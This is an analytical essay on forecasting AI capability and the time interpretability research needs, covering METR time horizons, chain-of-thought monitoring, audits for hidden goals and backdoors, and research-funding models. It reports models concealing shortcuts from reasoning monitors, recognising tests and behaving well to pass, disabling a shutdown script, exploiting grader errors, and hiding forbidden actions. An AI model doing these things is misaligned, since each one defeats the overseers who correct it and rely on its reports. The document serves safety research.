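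The right row depends on the danger. One of the 80 percent rows suits handing research over to AI, and the 20 percent row suits guarding against sabotage. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, so a small rise in a score could be a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. Lewis adds that any success rate at all would be transformative for something like making scientific breakthroughs. A capability curve can show that next year's model will be better, but not how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

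Confirming that a model had reached one of the later thresholds would also be hard. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The same design would take 16,700 hours for month-long tasks and 200,000 hours, or a hundred working years, for year-long ones. Each year-long task would take a person a full year to finish, and a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would grow tenfold in that time. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in METR's new task set are already estimates.

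### Test tasks and real work

All the dates in the table depend on the assumption that success on METR's tasks carries over to real work, which METR itself gives reasons to doubt. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs draw on earlier conversations and knowledge of a particular project. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, so an "eight-hour" task may take an experienced insider much less time. METR also found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

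Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. The OpenAI data comes from *Research acceleration* (2026), the November follow-up to the company's September report of the same name. According to Faisal, Naam put the 80 percent horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

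Naam compared these figures with the horizons predicted from the same models' scores on Epoch AI's index. The predicted horizons were 41 times longer for Google, at about six hours, and 33 times longer for OpenAI, at about nine hours. If AI improves equally fast on both kinds of work and its horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches any given horizon on real work 18 or 19 months later than on test tasks. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the delay is about three years.

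Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which look less reliable. They are based on a predicted 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. Kinniment and colleagues did report 27 hours in November, but as a 50 percent horizon, which would mean roughly seven hours at 80 percent. The larger ratios therefore seem almost four times too high, while the predictions of six and nine hours are close to METR's measurement.

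The gap also looks smaller at lower success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That puts their 50 percent horizon at roughly two and a half hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. A tenfold gap would delay a threshold by 12 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one.

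Impossible tasks may explain part of the difference between the two success rates. Suppose 15 percent of the tasks that researchers give an agent are impossible. To succeed at 80 percent of all tasks, the agent would have to complete 94 percent of the possible ones. On the curve used above, it could do that only for tasks a sixteenth as long as its 50 percent horizon, compared with a quarter as long if every task were possible. The impossible tasks would therefore shrink its 80 percent horizon fourfold with no change in its ability. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, is far ahead of the other two companies.

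A difference in growth rates would matter more than a fixed gap. Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continued, the delay would get longer every year. But four months of records from one company are weak evidence. OpenAI also reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, and harder tasks could hold down the success rate even as the agents improved.

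OpenAI's data may also overstate the agents' abilities. For its September figures, the company used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and it excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. Open-ended work is the most likely to have an uncertain outcome, so these figures are probably weak evidence of how well agents do it.

METR has tested models on some open-ended work. It asked them to design evaluations, none of which its staff found useful, and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the models scored the arguments worse than people did. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's results are evidence of a gap, but they also show progress on open-ended tasks.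 According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR has too few open-ended tasks to estimate a doubling time for judgement.

### How much of AI research has checkable answers

Weak judgement would matter less if a threshold depended mainly on checkable work, and much of AI research is checkable. A computer can measure a model's loss, its benchmark scores and how fast its code runs, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train agents to improve them. An agent may still be very useful to a researcher with good judgement even if it can't recognize promising research questions itself.

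A pilot experiment shows how quickly AI is improving at such work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The result supports the view that better models speed up checkable research, but it covers only one task, and METR chose the goal.

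Checkable work isn't always easy for AI, though. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Engineers can usually test whether inference code works and how fast it runs, so these failures suggest that the agents are held back not only by poor judgement but also by complexity and missing context.

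OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use of agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the agents' output. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

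How much this bottleneck matters depends on how the threshold is defined. Suppose decisions and judgement take 30 percent of a project's time and AI can't speed them up. Doing everything else three and a half times as fast would still double the project's pace. A threshold defined as a doubling of research speed could therefore arrive while people still make all the important decisions. If the threshold is instead the point at which a company could do without its researchers, AI would need good judgement too.

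Anthropic may already have crossed the first kind of threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra's reading of METR's assessment, that the company has apparently crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Superhuman AI researchers are still a forecast. Someone who thinks interpretability becomes necessary when AI speeds up research would conclude that it is already late. If it becomes necessary only when AI replaces researchers, there might be a year or more left.

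The case for waiting until AI replaces researchers is that people can catch problems while they remain involved. At OpenAI, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months included at least one human intervention. Each intervention slowed the work but made a person look at what the agent was doing. As agents improve, researchers will have fewer reasons to step in, and the company will lose some oversight without deciding to. The share of tasks that finish without intervention might therefore be a better guide than task length to when interpretability becomes necessary.

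### When written reasoning is no longer enough

Chain-of-thought monitoring could fail without any sudden gain in the abilities that forecasters track. It currently serves some of the purposes Amodei wanted interpretability to serve, and it is inexpensive because another AI model can read the reasoning. It is most reliable when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out intermediate steps, because a harmful plan that needs those steps will then leave a record.

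Newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra can solve more without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring what they write reveals less about how they reach their answers. Ordinary time horizons don't show this change, because a task counts as a success whether or not the model wrote anything down. Researchers could build a separate curve by making models answer immediately and measuring the longest tasks they complete. They would then watch for the date when that curve reached tasks as hard as forming a dangerous plan.

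Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, as summarised in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger volume of automatic processing beneath them. This suggests that a monitor reading only what a model writes would miss most of the model's computation, even if the model wrote down everything it could report. The finding could also make interpretability easier. If a model has to use the small set to plan deliberately, a tool that reads only that set might be enough to detect a plan.

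Training can weaken monitoring even when a model's abilities stay the same. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A team that looked only at the reasoning might have thought the penalty was working.

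The effect on a monitor is larger than it looks from those percentages. Suppose a model takes three shortcuts during a job, each with the same independent chance of going unmentioned, and the monitor notices every shortcut the model mentions. The chance that the monitor misses all three rises from about 1 in 700 to about 1 in 21. The model has become much harder to supervise without gaining any capability, so no capability forecast would have predicted the change.

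Developers have some control over this threshold. Google cited the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and a company that follows the same rule may be able to rely on monitoring for longer. But it would have to apply the rule without mistakes in every training run, and the rule doesn't help with models that no longer need to write down their reasoning.

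Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts, presumably because a shortcut leaves evidence in the finished work that people can compare with the model's reasoning. A model that intends to deceive its developers but hasn't yet acted leaves no such evidence. If it doesn't write the intention down either, the developers can find it only by looking inside the model.

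## Estimating how long interpretability research will take

A capability forecast estimates only *T* in the inequality *L* < *T*. The lead time *L*, the subject of premise 3, needs its own forecast, and forecasters have much less to base it on. Interpretability has no equivalent of METR's time horizon. Researchers have counted features, measured how closely a sparse autoencoder reproduces a model's internal activity, and rated how many neurons make sense to a person, but none of these measures the chance that a tool would catch a model that lies.

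Feature counts show how misleading such a number could be. Anthropic's 30 million features would need about five more doublings to reach the billion that Amodei thought a model might contain. If the count doubled every year from 2025, it would reach a billion in 2030, the early end of Amodei's range for reliable interpretability. The match means little, because a complete list of concepts wouldn't by itself reveal a fault. Amodei himself asked what use full knowledge of a model's concepts and circuits would be, and answered that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

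### A test for the 2027 goal

Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's essay doesn't specify which problems count, what share interpretability tools must find, how many false alarms they may raise, or which models they must work on. Two well-informed people could therefore look at the same results at the end of 2027 and disagree about whether Anthropic had met its goal.

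Suppose a model has 90 jailbreak vulnerabilities and 10 tendencies to deceive. A tool that finds 60 of the vulnerabilities and none of the tendencies to deceive has detected most of the problems, but it has missed the kind that ordinary testing is worst at finding. A useful test of such tools would set a separate pass mark for each kind of problem.

"Reliably" also needs a numerical definition. If the required detection rate is 90 percent, the tool could pass by finding 29 planted faults in a row, since a tool with a true rate of exactly 90 percent would do so less than 5 percent of the time. The test would need 46 planted faults if one miss were allowed, and 61 if two were allowed.

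False alarms are a serious risk when a tool looks in many places at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of places examined. Méloux and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders and other interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In a model with 30 million features, a check that wrongly flagged one feature in a million would give 30 false leads. The test should therefore include sound models and untrained networks, and the auditors shouldn't know which are which.

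The choice of model matters because a tool that works on a small model may fail on a large one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), which explains a change of direction by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long chains of thought and agents in complex environments, the conditions a safety team cares about most.

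A developer could meet all these requirements by planting faults in some copies of its current best model and leaving other copies unchanged. It would then randomly assign each copy to auditors who can only test its behaviour or to auditors who can also look inside it. If interpretability raised the detection rate from 60 to 80 percent, about 80 faulty copies in each group would give a four in five chance of confirming the difference. Those 160 audits would be a lot of work for human teams, but Nanda and colleagues report that researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out.

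Planted faults may still be easier to find than natural ones. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. To check for this, a developer could seal the tool's findings when releasing a model, then compare them a year later with the faults that users and investigators have discovered. The lead time has to include that year, so a tool that must be validated this way by the end of 2027 would need to be working by the end of 2026.

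### Evidence from audits and practical tasks

The blue-team exercise that Amodei described is the closest precedent for such a test. Marks and colleagues, who ran it, fine-tuned a model to pursue the hidden goal of doing whatever it predicted the automatic graders in its training would reward, including exploiting their errors. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the goal, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not.

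This result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much interpretability helped, because the training data also contained clues. With only three successes in four attempts, the data are also compatible with a true success rate between about 19 and 99 percent.

An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025 gives a more direct measure of what interpretability adds. Anthropic's usual tests found a 0 percent rate of misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on two prompts. In the example from Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, one prompt states that the model is in a test and the other that it is talking to a real user. The difference between the two patterns of activity is a steering vector, which researchers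 can add to or subtract from the model's activity. When Lindsey's team subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 percent.

Behavioural testing alone had missed the problem. But the model's true rate of bad behaviour may differ from 8 percent, because the vector only partly removed its awareness of being tested. Researchers must also rule out that the intervention itself causes some of the bad behaviour, which Nanda and colleagues call a core difficulty of this work.

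In another case, researchers didn't need to examine the model's internals. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. Interpretability has to beat simple methods like this, at least while models still write out the reasoning that matters.

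The same team found in its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders that a research metric can be badly misleading. It first judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity using only a few features at a time. New designs improved the scores, and the technique kept working on frontier models. But after six months, the researchers felt they had learned little about whether it would ever make a model understandable. They didn't know how small the error had to be, or how useful the tool would be at a given error.

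The team learned more once it tried practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. Results were also poor on unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model. Nanda found that sparse autoencoders performed worse than steering vectors and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activity, when researchers already knew which concept to detect or change. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, and had helped reveal a hidden goal and signs that a model was planning ahead. The team decided that these successes didn't justify so much of the field's effort and gave the work lower priority.

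Estimating a lead time from a falling error can be misleading. In the first half of 2024, a manager could have extrapolated the trend and announced a completion date, even though the researchers couldn't tell whether they were getting closer to a useful tool.

More recent work has focused on practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether a model's own neurons could serve as safety tools without extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. This method works well for faults introduced by fine-tuning,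 but faults already present in the original model would be much harder to find.

Auditors also have to sort through a lot of data. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. They averaged the model's activity over each message before looking for features. When the model gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the strongest averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a message 77 percent of the time. But matching features to the right message out of ten succeeded only 74 percent of the time with averaged features, compared with 95 percent with ordinary ones. The method makes auditing easier,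 but an auditor who relies on it could miss specific details.

### What a clean scan would prove

Amodei thought that recent results had put the field "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", though he called the remaining task Herculean. He expected a full scan to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. For that use, a scan that finds no problems has to be good enough evidence to justify releasing the model.

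Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doubts that interpretability can reliably find deceptive AI (*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, 2025). *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes his view that it could "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

The table uses illustrative numbers to show why the two results differ so much. It compares a scan that catches 30 percent of deceptive models with one that catches 90 percent. It assumes that 5 percent of new models have a hidden tendency to deceive and that each scan wrongly flags 1 percent of the models that don't.

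| Chance that the model is deceptive | Scan that catches 30% | Scan that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | 5% | 5% |
| After an alarm | 61% | 83% |
| After a clean result | 3.6% | 0.5% |

An alarm from the weaker scan is strong evidence of deception, but a clean result hardly changes the estimated chance of it. A company could use the weaker scan to decide which models to investigate, but would need the stronger one to support a decision to release. An alarm would be weaker evidence if false alarms were more common. If the weaker scan flagged 10 percent of sound models, an alarm would raise the chance of deception only to 14 percent.

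The lead time therefore depends on the intended use. By the time of the Sonnet 4.5 audit, interpretability could already find some problems that other tests miss. But Nanda doesn't expect current methods ever to provide assurance that a model has no serious problems. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he doesn't see a realistic world in which researchers understand enough of a model's complexities to give robust guarantees. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, said that in Nanda's view the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

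Nanda and colleagues describe several of the obstacles. One is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers switch a component off, so the experiment doesn't show what that component normally does. Another is that a modern agent produces its answer over many steps, including random choices and calls to outside tools. A researcher who understood how the model produces each word would still have to explain the whole sequence. Networks designed to be understandable from the start might avoid some of this, but the team saw no sign that they would become cheap enough for frontier use.

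These are reasons to doubt a particular goal, but Nanda doesn't conclude that interpretability is a bad investment. According to Henry, Nanda thinks no current line of research will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, and that helping with the systems that come before it "would be enough to justify investment". If Nanda is right, a deadline could be realistic for a partial tool, but a complete scan may never exist.

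### How two leading teams changed their plans

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up completely reverse-engineering models as its main aim. It now starts from a goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and chooses a task on current models that would show progress towards that goal. Researchers may still explore freely, but the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only when those fail.

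The team made the change partly because it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious research, including its own. It also saw new opportunities, because models had begun to show behaviours that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising tests and exploiting loopholes. Researchers had also become better at deliberately planting such behaviours, which let them check an explanation against a known answer.

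Nanda and colleagues put enough probability on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving within two to five years to favour work that could produce useful results in that time, since they thought those were the most important cases to influence. But they wanted useful results within about ten years regardless, and argued that quick feedback would be valuable even if AGI were 20 years away. A later forecast would therefore have made their plan somewhat less urgent but left most of it unchanged.

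On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team explained its own shift to work that should be useful within 18 months. Lindsey gives two main priorities: detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other AI models had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the company needed to explain the causes publicly.

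Those needs exist now, regardless of when powerful AI is forecast to arrive. Another of Lindsey's reasons is that the team expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become less effective. This is a kind of capability forecast, but it is based on comparisons between recent models and includes no date for reaching a threshold.

The two teams now look similar from outside, though they disagree somewhat about method. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a finding at the end of a project but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. They consider Lindsey's team unusually successful at open-ended exploration and don't expect most other researchers to match that success.

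Anthropic's new priorities fit the 2027 goal better than its old ones did, since detecting problems doesn't require fully explaining how a model works. The timing is still tight, because work that takes 6 to 18 months from December 2026 will produce results between June 2027 and June 2028. The audits so far have found specific faults in individual models but haven't established a detection rate across most kinds of problem. Anthropic might still meet a modest interpretation of the goal by the end of 2027, but the broad, dependable scan in Amodei's essay looks unachievable by then. The company has also set a dated goal in its later safety roadmap.

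Even a shorter research plan has to allow for more capable models. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about three times as long after six months and 32 times as long after 18. A tool that takes 18 months to develop on today's agents will have to work on agents that complete far longer tasks and probably write down less of their reasoning, which would give researchers less to check the tool's findings against. A capability forecast is useful even without a deadline, because it shows how far beyond its original test cases the tool must keep working.

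### The case for research without a date

Some researchers object to planning interpretability research around visible results. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader named Richard argued that the most important breakthroughs come from curiosity and are nearly impossible to justify in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. If they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, they might never have begun.

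Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, practical improvements, so anyone who thinks these can greatly reduce the risk should generally prefer them. Richard's examples are also all successes, so they show that undirected research sometimes has enormous benefits, but not how often. A safety team has to plan for the chance that it won't.

Suppose a line of basic research has a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough each year, regardless of how long it has been going. The chance of success within two years is 19 percent, the median wait is about six and a half years, and the chance of still having nothing after 20 years is 12 percent. After five years without a result, the expected remaining wait is as long as it was at the start. Such research may well be worth funding, but nobody could promise a breakthrough by 2027.

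Nanda and colleagues accept much of this. They think basic science may produce more of the rare, very large successes, and they want part of the field to pursue it, though they disagree among themselves about how much. But they argue that basic science attracts more researchers than its value warrants, because many find it the most appealing kind of work. They also argue that practical tasks can involve understanding, since a task can require predicting what will happen when someone changes part of the model.

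*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the practical approach more sharply. That approach compares interpretability with simpler methods on the same tasks, even though interpretability takes extra work, so the projects that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they explain anything. This worry is fair for deception detectors, because a good score on today's models could hide a failure on later ones. But work on sparse autoencoders in 2024 shows that researchers who avoid practical comparisons can also fool themselves.

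Researchers on long-term projects can still set intermediate milestones. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that better measures of understanding, followed by steady progress on those measures, could lead to a fully interpretable GPT-1, the small language model that OpenAI released in 2018. *PIRAMID progress and plans* sets targets for the next 6 to 12 months but warns that any of them may change. Such milestones can show whether a programme is making progress, but researchers can't easily use them to estimate a completion date, because nobody knows how many more steps lie between an interpretable GPT-1 and a dependable scan of a frontier model.

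### How new findings about neurons change the estimate

Late in 2026, several studies challenged an assumption behind much of the field's planning, that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire had helped to establish that view and now thinks it was mostly wrong. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

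In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so they don't form a trend. But anyone who had used the 2023 result to predict when researchers would understand most neurons would probably have given a date far later than 2026.

Cammarata attributes this to neurons learning to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Cammarata also went back to the image model on which researchers had based much of the old view. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements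 to the design that left the model's size and training data unchanged.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron contributes to a model's output. It uses the J-lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases.

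Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concluded that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. In one experiment, the team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model that were active for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. If so few neurons matter at a time, an auditor has much less to read.

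*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each model's loss to rise by at most 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A thousand-token answer from that model would involve about 286 million neuron activations. Even if every neuron had a clear label, an auditor would still have to work out which combinations amounted to a plan to deceive.

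These results don't directly contradict Cammarata's, because a neuron can have one clear job in a model that uses a great many neurons at once. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study to test the 90 percent figure. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, considers it reasonable to expect that at least some of the findings will carry over to the leading companies' private models, but notes that nobody outside the companies can check.

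Researchers could skip a stage of the work if these findings hold. If finding readable units inside a model accounted for two years of Amodei's most favourable five-year lead time, and neurons already provide those units, the lead time would fall to three years. With two years until the threshold, research would need to go 1.5 times as fast instead of 2.5 times. Under the least favourable figures, a ten-year lead time with one year available, removing four years would still leave six years of research to fit into one.

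The later stages could also take longer than planned, especially if the number of neurons to follow keeps rising with model size. AI agents may do much of that reading, so the estimate depends partly on the capability forecast it is meant to be compared with. In 2019, Cammarata and a colleague found the circuit that introduced the old view, and it shaped the field's plans for years before Cammarata concluded that they had misread it. A lead-time estimate from that period could have been careful about every stage and still have included a stage that nobody needed.

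## Allocating research effort when the date is uncertain

Even if premise 4 of the deadline argument is true and extra effort now would shorten the lead time for interpretability, a research leader still has to choose between small projects that finish soon and larger ones that may finish too late. Planning around a single forecast date can lead to the wrong choice, because the best plan for that date may do badly across the range of possible dates.

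### Planning for two dates at once

Suppose a safety team estimates a 55 percent chance that AI reaches the threshold in two years and a 45 percent chance that it takes eight. Programme A takes one year and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Programme B takes six years and cuts it by 30 points, but achieves nothing if AI reaches the threshold before the programme finishes.

The median date is two years away, so a team that plans for the median will choose A and get 10 points. B's expected value is higher, at 0.45 × 30 = 13.5 points. If *p* is the chance of the early date, B is better when 30(1 − *p*) > 10, or when *p* is below two thirds.

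The median is a poor guide to this choice. If the chance of the early date fell from 55 to 45 percent, the median would jump from two years to eight, but B would still be the better choice. If the chance rose from 60 to 70 percent, the median would stay at two years, but the better choice would change from B to A.

A team that can run the programmes one after the other does better still. The table assumes that their benefits add up.

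| Plan | Threshold in 2 years (55%) | Threshold in 8 years (45%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| B only | 0 points | 30 points | 13.5 points |
| A, then B | 10 points | 40 points | 23.5 points |

Running both takes seven years, which leaves one year to spare before the later date. That isn't much, given how hard it is to estimate lead times. If the team waited until the two-year mark to see whether the threshold had arrived, it would have no spare time.

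Real forecasts are spread over many more dates. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80 percent interval from about three years away to more than 100. Ord argues that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value because AI could arrive first, but would still be the right choice if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much as the alternatives. He also warns against choosing a plan to avoid regret. In the example, B would have been a better bet than A even though a team that ran only B would probably end up with nothing.

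### Early work and late work

The value of a piece of research also depends on when people do it. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord examined this for risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His main reason for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness, is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safe may find that a different kind matters more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

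Ord gives several reasons for starting some work early. Changing direction, building skills and improving an organisation are all worth more the sooner they happen. Early recruitment can multiply later effort, and Ord thought one hour of it might produce a hundred hours of work. Some research also has to go through many stages in order. Ord was least certain about this last reason, because the business examples he knew of needed only a couple of years' head start.

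He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on setting direction or building up the field was worth ten times as much. He therefore favoured spending a decade mostly on that work, followed by more research on specific risks. He still saw a place for some direct research in the first decade, to find out whether a risk was credible or to attract academics.

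That advice assumed a long wait. Ord cited a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and his decade of preparation ended in 2024. A new student who needs five years of training can't help if the threshold is only two years away. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem now, because researchers can study models that already recognise tests and exploit loopholes. Both changes favour more direct research than Ord recommended in 2014.

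### Models of spending over time

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, put numbers on this trade-off. They modelled a single funder who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Unspent money earns a return, and the funder can use the rest to buy research or influence over AI developers. In the simplest version, which has only research, spending *x* a year adds

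*x*^*η*

to the stock of research each year. The constant *η* is less than 1, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. If AGI arrives at time *t*, the chance of success *Q*(*t*) depends on the stock of research by then, along an S-shaped curve. The funder chooses a spending plan to maximise

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *Q*(*t*) *e*^(−*kt*) d*t*.

Here *p*(*t*), the probability distribution for when AGI arrives, replaces a single arrival date. The discount rate *k*, set at 2 percent a year, accounts for the chance that another disaster makes the work useless.

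The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030 in the full model.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders of AI safety were then spending at most 3 percent a year, less than any figure in the table. An earlier median AGI date always raises the best spending rate, but the effect of difficulty depends on the date. If safety is hard, the funder should spend quickly when AGI is near and save when it is far off. Saving is better in the second case because a little research achieves almost nothing on the flat part of the S-curve, and savings can eventually pay for enough to reach the steep part.

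A second version of the model covers people and skills instead of money. Its best plan puts maximum effort into direct work only after AGI's most likely arrival date, because a community can gain more by growing than it loses by waiting, as long as it grows faster than the chance of AGI arriving falls. A commenter on a forum copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this very counterintuitive and asked whether it was "maybe a reductio against the model". The result is at least a reason not to follow the model's exact schedule.

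We can test premise 4 with the constant *η*. Cook's best guess at its value for research was 0.3, which means that doubling the annual budget makes research only 1.23 times as fast. Making research *s* times as fast takes *s*^(1/*η*) times the money. Under the favourable version of Amodei's figures, interpretability had to go 2.5 times as fast if there was no delay, which would take about 21 times the budget with *η* at 0.3. With a two-year delay, it had to go 1.25 times as fast, which would take about twice the budget.

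So extra effort helps, but money alone probably couldn't close the gap in the time available. How much it helps is very uncertain. Cook's 90 percent interval for *η* runs from 0.1 to 0.6, and across that range the 2.5-fold speed-up would take from about five to 9,500 times the budget. Cook spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of the model's inputs.

The model also assumes that spending can't change the date of AGI, and it leaves out AI's help with the research unless the user adjusts other inputs to imitate it. Cook and Corlouer thought its biggest weakness was its poor treatment of research that other people would do anyway. Saving is also riskier than the model suggests. More than half of the wealth they counted when estimating the available funds belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the month after they published.

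### What a better forecast is worth

Cook (2022) used the same model in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* to estimate the value of improving a forecast. Cook compared two distributions for the arrival of AGI. The "short" one has a median of 2027 and a middle half from 2025 to 2030, and the "medium" one has a median of 2039 and a middle half from 2030 to 2060. Utility is again the discounted chance of success. According to Cook's summary, a funder who goes from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and revises the spending schedule to match, raises utility by 40 percent. The opposite change raises it by 20 percent.

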